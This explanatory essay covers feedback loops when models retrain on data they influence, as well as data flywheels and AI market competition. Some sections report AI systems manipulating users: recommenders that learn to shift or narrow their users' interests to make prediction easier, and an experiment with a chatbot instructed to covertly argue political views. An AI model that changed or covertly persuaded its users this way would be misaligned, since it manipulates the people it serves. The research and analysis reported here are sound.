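If the first model predicts 0, people watch for 10 minutes. The platform retrains the model, which now predicts 10, and people watch for 15. The next predictions are 15 and 17.5, and later ones approach 20. At 20, people watch for 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 minutes, so the prediction is correct and retraining changes nothing.

If the outcome is a + b × prediction, the stable prediction is a ÷ (1 − b), and each retraining multiplies the gap between the current prediction and the stable one by b. The predictions settle if b is between −1 and 1. If a is 10 and b is 1.5, predictions that start at 10 rise to 25, 47.5 and 81.25, and keep growing at least until people have no more time in the day. If b is below −1, as it might be with a very popular navigation app, the predictions alternate between too high and too low, and the error grows each time.

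Perdomo and colleagues prove a similar result for models with many weights. Retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ ÷ β

Here ε is the most the data can shift when the weights change by one unit. The curvature of the loss, γ, measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their best values, and β measures how quickly the slope of the loss can change. For squared error in the video example, γ and β are equal and ε is 0.5, so the condition holds.

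The proof requires a bowl-shaped loss with a single lowest point. Perdomo and colleagues show that without this shape, retraining can swing back and forth forever even when the model has very little influence. A neural network's loss generally isn't bowl-shaped, so for a chatbot the condition is only a rough guide.

### Why a settled system may still be a bad one

In the video example, the platform's own promotion accounts for half of the 20 minutes, but the platform can't tell this from its data at the stable point. It can also rank videos wrongly. Suppose people would watch a second video for 12 minutes without promotion, but promotion increases its watch time less, with b = 0.2. Its stable prediction is 15 minutes, so the platform ranks it below the first video even though people like it more.

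*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a simulated recommender whose decisions changed the behavior it learned from. A positive decision raised the chance of a positive outcome by 20%, and a negative decision lowered it by 20%. The model started without bias, but after about 10,000 steps of retraining, its estimates of people's real interests had settled at about 0.2 too high for one group and 0.2 too low for the other. It had learned to predict what people would click on after its recommendations had influenced them.

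A stable model may also be worse than the optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and their formulas also apply to late invoices. Suppose 60% of a shop's reliable customers and 40% of its risky ones would pay on time without forecasts. The owner is friendlier to customers with good forecasts, so each percentage point a forecast is above or below 50% raises or lowers the customer's true chance of paying on time by a quarter of a point.

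| | Stable model | Optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for reliable customers | 63.3% | 70% |
| Reliable customers who pay on time | 63.3% | 65% |
| Forecast for risky customers | 36.7% | 30% |
| Risky customers who pay on time | 36.7% | 35% |
| Average squared error | 0.232 | 0.230 |

The optimal model's forecasts are too extreme, but its average error is lower because those forecasts make the customers more predictable. The forecasts also make risky customers pay late more often, so the model is optimal only in terms of the loss. A developer who wants a model that is good for shops and their customers has to include what happens to them in the loss.

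In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out that stable models can be far from optimal, and they develop methods that aim for the optimum directly. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that this is difficult because confirming that a model is optimal requires knowing how people would respond to every other model the developer might have released, whereas confirming that it is stable requires only the data it produces.

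### Measuring and damping the feedback

Hardt shows that a developer may need only two rounds of retraining to measure the feedback. In the video example, the predictions rise from 10 to 15 to 17.5 minutes. The second increase is half the first, so b = 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 × 10 from 15 leaves 10 minutes, which is how long people would watch without the feedback. The platform can then calculate the stable value of 20 minutes without retraining again.

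This works only if nothing else, such as the season, changes what people watch between the rounds. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) extends the theory to cases where both the model and the outside world change the data, and identifies conditions under which retraining still keeps up with those changes.

Hardt also proves that a penalty on large predictions can stop a runaway loop. With a penalty of strength δ, the update in the video example becomes

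new prediction = (10 + b × old prediction) ÷ (1 + δ)

With b = 1.5 and δ = 1, the predictions start at 5, 8.75 and 11.56 and approach 20 instead of growing without limit. But people then watch for 40 minutes, twice as long as predicted. If b is the same for every video, all the predictions are too low by the same factor and the ranking is still right. The penalty makes the loop settle, but it doesn't stop the platform from influencing what people watch.

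The users a developer can observe may also react to its model's predictions differently from everyone else. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) find that in the worst case, existing users make the predictions come true while the wider population does the opposite. They also find a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it, so a developer whose model strongly influences its users will find it harder to learn how other people behave.

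### Learners that gain by changing their users

A recommender can become more accurate by learning what its users like or by making them easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as any change that an algorithm causes in its own future data. Such a change can be desirable, since a system that warns drivers of collisions should reduce collisions. But a news site that drives away moderate readers because readers with extreme views are easier to predict has made its prediction task easier without getting better at prediction.

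Krueger and colleagues found that whether a learner exploits this opportunity depends on how the developer trains it, even if the measure of performance stays the same. In one test, an agent repeatedly chose between "defect" and "cooperate". Defecting earned half a point more in the current round but reduced the next round's reward by a full point. The researchers rewarded the agent only for the current round, so it was supposed to defect. Cooperating would mean it had learned to give up reward now to improve its own future circumstances.

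With ordinary training, agents almost always learned to defect. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a learner, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly varies their settings. With large populations, agents often learned to cooperate. A copy that had cooperated in the previous round scored higher in the current one, so selection tended to keep it. Even without this selection, Q-learning, a common algorithm, cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs.

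The team also built a toy news recommender. Showing a story increased a reader's interest in that subject, and readers who liked the top story became more likely to return. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed the readers' interests more and the mix of readers faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader remained. The researchers designed the readers to be changeable, so the experiment shows how training can increase such changes, but not how large they are on a real news site.

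Developers who compare versions in live tests may create a similar selection process without meaning to. Suppose a developer trains every version only on users' immediate reactions, but keeps whichever version has the most active users after three months. If one version makes people more dependent on it, the developer will tend to keep that version, even though no training step rewarded dependence.

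### How far people pick up a model's bias

These loops matter only if people change in response to what a model tells them. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested this in experiments with 1,401 people. In the first, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces in each set were more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were more sad. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on those judgements, then had a new group of 50 people work with it. Each person gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own.

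| Who judged | Sets judged "more sad" |
|---|---|
| First group of people | 53.1% |
| Network trained on their judgements | 65.3% |
| Second group, before working with the network | 49.9% |
| Second group, while working with the network | 56.3% |
| Second group, in the last of six blocks | 61.4% |

The second group's figures are for their first answers, given before they saw the network's answer for that set, so they were learning its bias and not just copying its answers. When the researchers replaced the network with other people's judgements, the second group's bias did not grow significantly. People changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the network, compared with 11% of disagreements with another person.

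The network exaggerated the bias because the judgements were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct labels with a 3% bias, it reproduced the 3%. When they trained it on random labels with the same bias, it judged every set to be more sad, since that was the only pattern it could find. Records of what happened after advice are also noisy, so a model trained on them could exaggerate a small bias in the same way.

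Other experiments produced smaller effects. In one, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. Working with an algorithm that guessed about 25 points too high raised their average bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points. An accurate algorithm helped, reducing average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. In another experiment, 100 people chose which of six faces was most likely to belong to a financial manager. After they saw images of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men, they chose white men 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4%. The rate did not rise in a control group that saw abstract patterns.

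In the experiment with faces, people's bias roughly doubled in one turn of the loop, from 3.1 points in the first group to 6.3 in the second. Glickman and Sharot did not retrain the network on the second group's answers, so nobody knows whether a second turn would double the bias again. If every turn did, the bias would grow until it reached its maximum. They also did not test how long the bias lasts, and the people who worked alone lost most of their initial bias with practice.

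### Beliefs that return as evidence

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that such a loop could leave a whole population confident in a false belief. Suppose a shop owner tells an assistant that stern letters work, and the developer trains the model on many such conversations. When the assistant later recommends stern letters, the owner takes this as independent confirmation, although the advice came partly from what the owner had said. The owner becomes more confident and says so in the next conversation.

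In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people share estimates of an unknown quantity. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. The group reaches the truth if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, and otherwise settles on a false value. With 100 people, it settles on a false value once both weights exceed 0.1. The weight on each person's belief normally shrinks as the group grows, so a chatbot with a billion users isn't necessarily far past the threshold.

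The team also simulated 100 people with a small language model. Each one repeatedly consulted an "authority" that had learned its views from the group. On all four topics, the group converged on an extreme position. But the simulated people never received new evidence, which could correct a false belief in reality.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in 837,989 conversations from an earlier release of WildChat. They measured how varied people's messages were on morality, politics and religion, then checked whether the trend changed when the site switched to a new version of GPT. On their main measure, variety began to fall faster at all three switches. In a separate analysis of the most active users, all six measures pointed in the same direction, but only two results were statistically significant. Over the whole period, variety fell among people using GPT-4 and rose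 among those using GPT-3.5.

Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence. Even if the new versions did reduce variety, that would not establish a loop, because a new version could attract different questions whether or not OpenAI had trained it on users' beliefs. They suggest that AI companies run randomised tests, which outside researchers can run only on a much smaller scale.

Some evidence also suggests that people counteract the narrowing. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which groups of AI models revising stories lost variety, while mixed groups of people and models kept a better balance between creativity and variety.

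### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The most realistic test of how much a chatbot changes its users' opinions comes from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot service and had people use it for four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks:

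- One group used a chatbot with instructions to argue against the person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.
- A control group used the ordinary chatbot.
- The third group also used the ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

| | Covert argument for eight weeks | One open conversation |
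|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a specific payment | 1 point | 21 points |
| 95% confidence interval for that change | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |

The covert chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in its group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added news stories and suggested topics to encourage it. This rarity explains only part of the difference, because the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations among people who did encounter the arguments. A brief mention in a conversation about something else is probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument. People in the covert group were also slightly more likely to consider the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

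The instructions stayed the same throughout, so this was not a learning loop. With feedback from the results, a model might learn which people and openings gave it the most influence. Velez and colleagues note that training can make a model more persuasive than instructions alone. However, they chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to move, and paid people to have at least ten conversations a week.

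### A small average effect across a billion people

Scaled to OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users, the experiment's confidence interval runs from 19 million people moving away from the intended view to 44 million moving towards it. The experiment therefore doesn't support the claim that covert persuasion could change the minds of one percent of those users, or 12 million people. The chatbot also argued against whatever each person already believed, which pushed supporters and opponents of basic income towards each other. Total support could have stayed the same while both groups moved.

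A small effect can still matter if it pushes everyone in the same direction. Velez and colleagues point out that an effect of this size could decide a close election. A small average effect can also hide a large effect on a few people.

How much a small effect grows depends on how much of it each retraining passes on. If a model moves opinion by one point and each retraining passes on half of the previous change, the total is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5), or two points. If each retraining passes on 90%, the total is ten points. Velez and colleagues measured the initial effect, and Glickman and Sharot measured one cycle of a feedback loop in a laboratory task. Nobody has measured how much of a change in opinion retraining a deployed chatbot passes on.

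### Ways to detect and limit the change

The most direct check is to keep a randomly chosen group of users on an older model for a year or more. If the other users' opinions or requests change and this group's do not, the newer models probably caused the change. A group large enough to detect a one-point difference would be about 0.003% of OpenAI's weekly users. The group would miss a year of improvements, though, and the developer would have to fix any dangerous faults in the old model. The comparison also can't show how the old model itself has changed people, which would require a group that doesn't use the assistant at all.

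Randomised exposure can show what people would choose with less steering. In the video example, the platform could give a small random sample of videos the same prominence, whatever it predicts for them. People would then watch the first video for 10 minutes and the second for 12, showing that the second should rank higher. An assistant could list suitable accounting programs in random order for some shop owners and train on what they choose. Randomising removes the effect of the current ranking, but not any change in taste that earlier recommendations have caused.

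A developer could also subtract a penalty from the reward:

reward − λ × change in users' preferences that the model caused

Developers could use the group on the older model to estimate that change, and λ sets how much it counts. But people should sometimes change their minds. A shop owner who learns from the assistant that stern letters drive customers away has benefited from its influence. Krueger and colleagues therefore distinguish between removing a model's incentive to change people and giving it an incentive to keep them as they are, and often prefer removing the incentive.

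Researchers tried to remove a learner's incentive to change its users by rotating learners between separate copies of the environment. A learner that changed its users would soon leave them to another learner. This worked well in simple tests but not in a news recommender.

Models can also be trained to discount information that originally came from AI, so that they don't count the same evidence twice. In a simulation in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026), people repeated an AI's claims back to it without adding any evidence. Training a model to recognise this reduced three measures of drift and error by 65% to 77% for one family of models and 79% to 91% for another. This will be harder in real conversations, because people may not remember where they got an opinion.

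### What EU law requires

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers of these systems must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and must take suitable measures against any such loops that remain. Recital 155 adds that monitoring after release is important for dealing with the risks of systems that keep learning.

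The Act was originally due to apply in general from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), left that date in place for many rules but not for those on high-risk systems. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates, and National Law Review lists examples of what they cover:

| High-risk systems | Examples | Rules apply from |
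|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in sensitive fields | Employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into regulated products | Medical devices, machinery, toys | 2 August 2028 |

A general assistant that advises shops on late invoices would probably not count as high-risk, but a system that decides who can get a loan would. The wording also leaves room for dispute about whether the rule covers a model that stays fixed in use while its developer retrains it separately and releases a new version each month. Because the rule concerns biased outputs, it may not cover a recommender that predicts its users accurately after making them more predictable.

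## Estimating how much a model gains from more users

People often cite a data flywheel as a reason to expect the largest AI company to stay ahead. The idea combines two claims:

- **Learning:** more use improves the model.
- **Demand:** a better model attracts more use.

The claim that training on use improves a model and the claim that a better model attracts more users can each be true without the other. Cursor's live tests showed small gains from training Composer on use, but didn't show that those gains attracted more programmers. A developer could also attract millions of users by buying more chips to improve its model, without ever training on their conversations. Even if both claims are true, each round of gaining users and improving the model may add less than the one before.

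### When growth runs away

A simple model shows how strong the two effects have to be. Let D be the amount of usable data a developer has collected and E the model's error, such as the share of tasks it gets wrong. Suppose that

E = c × D^(−a)

When a learning curve follows a power law, error falls by the same percentage every time the data double. *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity* (2019) reports that power laws are typical of learning curves in early theoretical work on neural networks, although that work also found curves with sudden, steep drops.

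Suppose also that new data arrive faster when the error is lower:

rate of new data = k × E^(−h)

The number h measures how strongly use responds to quality. If h is 2, a 1% fall in error brings in about 2% more data per week. Putting the first formula into the second, and combining the constants into K, gives

rate of new data = K × D^(a × h)

Dividing by D gives the percentage growth rate, K × D^(a × h − 1). If a × h is below 1, this rate falls as data accumulate. If a × h is exactly 1, the rate stays constant and growth is exponential. If a × h is above 1, the rate keeps rising and growth is faster than exponential.

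Take a = 0.1 as an illustration. Doubling the data cuts error by 7%, and ten times the data cuts it by 21%. Runaway growth needs h above 10, which means that a 7% cut in error would have to more than double the flow of data. Below that level, feedback still helps. For a developer that started with very little data, the model predicts these changes when its time in use grows tenfold:

| h | Data grow by a factor of | Error falls by |
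|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 10 | 21% |
| 2 | 18 | 25% |
| 5 | 100 | 37% |
| 8 | 100,000 | 68% |

A developer could replace the illustrative value of a with a measured one by training the same model on different fractions of its user data and measuring the error each time. Results from the 2019 self-feeding chatbot give a rough estimate. Adding 120,000 examples from deployment to 20,000 ordinary ones cut the chatbot's error from 69.7% to 60.3%, which implies an a of about 0.07. When it started with 131,000 ordinary examples, a was about 0.05.

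To measure h, a developer could give randomly chosen users a slightly worse model and see how much less usable data those users produce. The result may be lower than the change in traffic suggests. For example, a developer that learns mainly from complaints will get fewer per user as the model improves.

The formula also leaves out every source of improvement other than user data. If user data were a tenth of everything the model learned from, and each example were worth the same, doubling the user data would cut error by only about 1%. h must also eventually fall, because a company can't keep doubling its users once most people have an account, although each person's agents could still do more work.

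In the same model, a large lead in data can shrink to a small one. Suppose one developer starts with ten times as much data as another, a is 0.1 and h is 2. By the time the smaller developer has 243 times its original amount, the larger one has only 8% more data than the smaller one. This assumes that people respond to each product's quality separately. If they compare the two and all choose the better one, a tiny advantage can bring in most of the market. So h can be much higher for one company competing with an equal than for the industry as a whole.

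### What search engines learn from more searches

Search engines provide some of the best evidence on how much a system learns from more users, because every search leaves a record of what the person clicked. For *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025) worked with Cliqz, a small German search engine. Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and answered the same 5,000 queries 12 times, each time using a different share of its data on past searches, from 0.1% to 100%. People rated the results for 493 of these queries without knowing which engine had produced them.

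For popular queries, the quality of results stopped improving at about 20% of Cliqz's data, where it was comparable to Google's. For rare queries, which people entered about once a week each, quality was still rising when Cliqz used all its data, but was well below Google's. Rare queries made up 74% of searches. The experiment probably understates the value of data, since Cliqz did not retrain its algorithm on the smaller amounts. It also can't show whether more data would have let Cliqz match Google.

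Klein and colleagues also cite an experiment at a smaller Chinese search engine that had been using the market leader's data. When it lost access, the click-through rate on its search suggestions fell by 4.6%.

The amount of data an engine has on each person matters too. Schäfer and Sapi (2023), in *Complementarities in learning from data*, found in Yahoo's logs that the engine learned more efficiently across users when it had more data on individual users. A click on a page about cars is better evidence of what a person meant by "jaguar" if the engine has a record of whether that person usually reads about cars or about animals. Similarly, a report that an early-payment discount failed is more useful if the developer knows what kind of customers the shop has.

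Studies outside search also find diminishing returns. *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2019) studied Amazon's sales forecasts. The forecasts for a product improved as Amazon observed it for longer, but each extra week helped less. Observing more products in the same category made no noticeable difference. *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws* (2021) also found diminishing returns in two recommendation datasets, one of them of film ratings. It proposes that companies stop collecting personal data once the expected gain drops below a set level.

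Many of the questions people ask a language model are rare, as they are with a search engine. If 1% of users report back, OpenAI could need nearly five years to collect enough reports to compare two similar pieces of advice about invoices, and a rival with a tenth as many users would need nearly fifty. For a very common question, both would soon have enough reports, so the difference in size would hardly matter.

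But Cliqz mostly counted clicks on the same or similar queries, whereas a language model can apply what it learns from one kind of question to another. Learning how its advice on chasing late invoices turned out may improve its advice on chasing late rent. This transfer could help a small developer's model answer rare questions, or let a large developer keep gaining from data long after a search engine would have stopped. The search studies can't show which effect is larger.

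### Whether better results attract more users

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, tested both halves of the flywheel for Microsoft's search engine, Bing. To measure learning, they followed 43,991 new queries for a year. Each doubling of the number of searches for a query raised the share of people who clicked on the top result by roughly the same small amount. They estimate that Google's data would raise that share from 23.5% to 24.8%.

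If every search without such a click counted as an error, a would be roughly 0.01, and runaway growth would require h above about 100. This conversion is crude because people often find what they need without clicking on the top result, but it suggests that 0.1 is not a pessimistic choice for a search engine that already has a lot of data.

To measure demand, the researchers offered Google users $10 to switch to Bing for two weeks. For some of them, a browser extension reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results. These people rated Bing's results as less relevant, but Bing's share of their later searches fell by only 3.4 percentage points. The estimate is imprecise, and the true fall could have been anything from zero to about nine points.

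Allcott and colleagues then combined the two measurements in a simulation of the US desktop market. If Bing became the default engine in every browser, Google's share would fall from 88.9% to 50.1%, or to 50.0% after accounting for the improvement from Bing's extra data. They call this part of the work speculative because estimating the value of data required strong assumptions. But this feedback remained minor even when they assumed the strongest response to quality that their data allowed.

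Habit and unfamiliarity had much larger effects. When the researchers asked Google users to choose an engine, 1.2% switched to Bing. Among those who had been paid to try Bing for two weeks, 33% chose to keep using it. So a company can keep a very large market share with hardly any help from a flywheel, and an AI company's user numbers are poor evidence that it has one.

Klein and colleagues are more supportive of requiring large search engines to share their data. They consider sharing necessary for competition but probably not sufficient. The two studies' findings are easier to reconcile than their recommendations. Cliqz was far smaller than Bing and had more to gain from each additional search, and the Cliqz experiment did not test whether better results would have attracted users.

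Demand for AI may respond more strongly to quality than demand for search. Someone can skip a bad search result in a second, but a mistake by an agent halfway through a long task may ruin the whole task. Suppose a task has 100 steps and the agent fails if it gets any of them wrong. Cutting the error rate per step by 21%, from 1% to 0.79%, raises its chance of finishing from 37% to 45%. Customers might well switch suppliers for that improvement, so h could be higher for agents than for search engines.

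### When learning from customers protects a company

In Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, the economists model two companies that compete on price while learning from their customers. The value of a company's product is

value = s + f(N)

Here s is the product's value without learning, N is the number of customers the company has learned from, and f is its learning curve, which eventually flattens. In the basic version, everyone buys the product that offers the most value for its price, so the winner learns more and its advantage grows.

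However, an entrant with less data can still win if it has more left to learn. Suppose both products are worth 10 without learning. Learning has added 4 of a possible 5 to the incumbent's product, and none of a possible 8 to the entrant's. The entrant has to charge at least 4 less than the incumbent to win customers today, but its product will eventually be worth 18 against the incumbent's 15. If the later profits are large enough, they will more than cover the entrant's early subsidies to customers. An AI company with a better training method could be in the entrant's position, since it would learn more from each conversation.

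In the theory, learning can also be across users, where one customer's data improve the product for everyone, or within users, where they improve it only for that customer. Notes about one shop's customers, an example of learning within users, make the shop less willing to leave but don't help the company win anyone new. When a product has both kinds of learning, people have a reason to choose the one they expect others to choose, even if it is free and they can switch at any time, because their choice affects how good the product will be for them later.

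*Is knowledge power?* (Hagiu and Wright) describes conditions in which customer data give a company little protection from competitors. People buy televisions mainly for the picture, so a television maker gains little from knowing what they watch. A smart thermostat soon learns when its owner wants the heating on, which helps explain why the early leader, Nest, now has strong competitors. Data also lose value if they go out of date faster than the company collects them. One of the reward models for Meta's chatbot went out of date within a month.

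The most lasting advantage of having more users comes from rare cases that customers care about. A driver-assistance system may reach 90% accuracy after a moderate amount of driving and need far more to reach 99.99%, but people may not trust it with their lives without that improvement. Unlike dinner suggestions, medical and legal advice probably also need to be reliable in rare cases.

### Patel's two forecasts

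Patel (2025) expected learning from deployment to have diminishing returns in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. If an AI company deploys agents as consultants, the first thousand will each learn a lot, but the millionth is unlikely to see something important that all the others missed. He suggested that the gains might follow a power law in the number of agents. With an exponent of 0.1, going from a thousand agents to a million would halve the error, and going from one million to two million would cut it by another 7%.

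He also pointed out that earlier supposed flywheels, including user engagement with chatbots, had done little to reduce competition. The three leading companies kept changing rank, often within a month. He wasn't sure why, but suggested that rivals hired each other's staff, heard rumours or reverse-engineered each other's products. He expected continual learning to arrive gradually and rivals to copy each advance.

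By 2026 his emphasis had changed. *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* forecasts that the returns to being ahead will accelerate once deployment becomes part of training, because the best model will attract the most complicated and useful work and improve further from the feedback. He also expects leading companies to gain a lasting advantage they now lack, because leaving a model that has learned a customer's business would be like dismissing an experienced employee.

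The forecasts partly concern different periods. The later one depends on models that learn well from work, which the earlier flywheels lacked. Even in 2025, Patel accepted that a company could win outright if it alone suddenly solved continual learning. A customer can also become locked in while the returns to more data diminish, because lock-in depends on what the model knows about that customer, not on how much it has learned from everyone.

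How much of a model's improvement will come from deployment remains in dispute. Suppose that better algorithms, more computing power and purchased data halve every company's error each year. A company with ten times its rival's user data has 21% less error if a is 0.1, but the rival reaches the same level four months later through general progress. If general progress cuts error by only 10% a year, the rival needs more than two years to catch up. User data could therefore become important if other sources of improvement slow down, even if it has mattered little so far.

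However, a lead can become more valuable without accelerating. In the simple model, returns accelerate only if a × h exceeds 1, and Patel gives no measurement of either. An AI company could provide one by reporting how much its model improves when it trains on twice as much deployment data, with everything else unchanged.

### Who has the users and who has the best model

User numbers alone don't seem to decide which company has the best model. OpenAI and Google are among the companies with the most users to learn from. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, ranked a Google model first in October 2026 (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*). But the next month, it ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*).

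Such a quick change at the top fits Patel's description of companies that keep changing places, and it counts against a strong flywheel based on the number of users alone. But the gap can be larger on harder work. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on a test of real freelance projects, compared with about 21% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-6 Astra.

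These rankings can't separate the effect of user data from the effects of computing power or research skill. A company with fewer users may also collect more useful data if they bring longer and harder tasks. For example, an agent may learn more from one programmer who runs its code and reports the errors than from many people who ask for a recipe and never come back.

Korinek and Vipra (2025), in *Concentrating intelligence*, find fierce competition among the leading developers, but also significant economies of scale that may concentrate the market. An OECD policy brief describes foundation models as a dynamic part of the AI market over the previous three years, but also identifies structural risks to competition.

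### How rivals catch up without the users

A language model's answers reveal much of what it has learned. If millions of conversations have taught an assistant to recommend sending invoices on the day of delivery, a rival can find this out by asking the assistant. The rival can also train its own model on thousands of the assistant's answers. Liu, Zhang and Choi's Mistral model, for example, improved a lot by imitating GPT-4o-mini's answers, even without training on user complaints.

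Hagiu and Wright note that rivals can copy visible improvements, such as a design feature, much more easily than improvements inside a company's operations, such as how a call centre assigns its staff. Improvements to an agent that works inside a customer's systems are closer to the second kind, because a rival may see the finished report but not the searches, failed attempts and corrections that produced it. Copying also takes time, and the original company may have improved further by then.

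Developers can also buy data. Patel quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who says that companies have paid doctors, people with PhDs and other experts billions of dollars to write questions, answers and examples of reasoning. Substitutes for user data can weaken a product's lead, as in speech recognition. Early software had to learn each user's voice, which favoured established products, but later systems trained on existing recordings could understand a new speaker with little or no practice.

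A developer can also pay for outcome reports by running a trial. It could pay 3,000 shop owners $20 each to try one of two pieces of invoice advice, chosen at random, and report what happened. That would cost $60,000 plus the work of running the trial, and would produce as many reports as 12 volunteers a week would provide in nearly five years. This is practical for a few thousand important questions, but not for every question a billion people might ask.

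Data from a company's other products may help it catch up or stay ahead. An article in Network Law Review argues that data from one product can often improve a company's other AI products. But even a large collection may lack the data a new product needs. Hagiu and Wright describe x.ai, a company whose AI agent arranged meetings by email. Its founder argued that Google's large store of emails and calendars was no threat because it contained no examples of people negotiating with an agent.

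### What makes customers stay

In the search experiment, switching engines was almost effortless, but about a third of users paid so little attention that they would stay with whatever engine they had. An assistant that has learned a company's procedures could make switching harder. *The AI Boom Is Following a Familiar Script*, from the economic consultancy Fideres, describes how business customers build integrations, specially trained models and internal procedures around one supplier, so that a competitor has to be dramatically better to be worth the move. It adds that AI tools could also weaken this lock-in.

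Users who switch assistants can easily take some of what the old one learned with them. A shop owner can export a chat history and give it to a new assistant, which can read years of notes in minutes. Skills stored in personalised weights are harder to move, because another company's model can't use them directly. The more an assistant learns through its weights instead of its notes, the harder it will probably be to switch.

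A customer can become locked in even if the developer learns nothing from it that helps other customers. AI companies have generally excluded business customers' data from training by default, so a firm could come to depend on an assistant that has information about its accounts while contributing nothing to the shared model. Patel expects AI companies to try to change this. They might offer discounts to customers who allow training on their work, especially difficult and valuable work, or refuse to sell their best models to those who don't. If these tactics succeed, customers who find it hard to leave would also supply data that improve the model and attract new customers.

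### When public answers become private logs

Before chatbots, programmers often asked for help on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site. Other programmers suggested solutions, voted on them and commented when one didn't work, and the asker could mark the answer that solved the problem. This gave every AI developer free training data, some of which recorded whether advice had worked.

When a programmer asks a chatbot instead of posting on a public Q&A site, the information stays in one company's logs. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with similar sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then less capable. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25%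 relative to those sites.

This can strengthen a leading company even if its own returns to data are diminishing, because its rivals lose access to new public answers. The old ones remain available, but they won't cover a programming tool released next year. A new developer would have to buy answers about that tool, copy them from another model or attract enough users to collect its own.

When programmers ask their questions in private chats instead of on Stack Overflow, some of the knowledge never reaches any AI developer. On Stack Overflow, other people could correct a wrong answer, and everyone could see the correction. In a private chat, a programmer may close the window without saying that the answer worked, or may accept a bad answer and never find out that it was wrong.

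Competition researchers disagree about how much it matters who controls such data. The Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026) argues that regulators' concerns are overstated and that intervening in advance could harm innovation. *Layered Data, Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026) argues that market power depends less and less on the datasets a company already holds, and more on controlling how future data are generated and who can use them. The decline of Stack Overflow fits Radsch's view better, since the old answers are still public but fewer new ones are being posted.

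Forcing companies to share their logs would not necessarily solve the problem. Hagiu and Wright find that companies may compete less hard for customers if they expect to have to share what they learn from them. Customers could then lose some of the low prices and free services that companies offer to get their data. Conversations with an assistant also contain far more personal information than most questions on a public forum. A developer would have to remove much of this information before sharing the conversations, including some of the details that explain why the advice worked.

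## What learning from deployment implies for AI forecasts

Forecasts of AI progress depend partly on where the next large gains will come from. AI systems might take over AI research inside laboratories and quickly design better successors. Or they might improve mainly by doing jobs across the economy and learning from the results, in which case their progress would depend on how soon those results appear.

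Many people at the leading companies expect the gains to come from the laboratories. If each model is better than the last at building its successor, progress could keep speeding up until it produced superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at almost everything. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic already delegates a growing share of AI development to its own models, though they can't yet develop a successor by themselves. In *Import AI 455*, Jack Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at more than 60%.

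Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines two obstacles to such an explosion. Limited computing power restricts how many experiments a laboratory can run at once, and each new model could take months to train. Forethought thinks better algorithms could plausibly overcome both. Neither obstacle involves users, so on this view a laboratory could in principle do most of the work of improving its AI without users.

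### Reed's case that AI has to practise in the world

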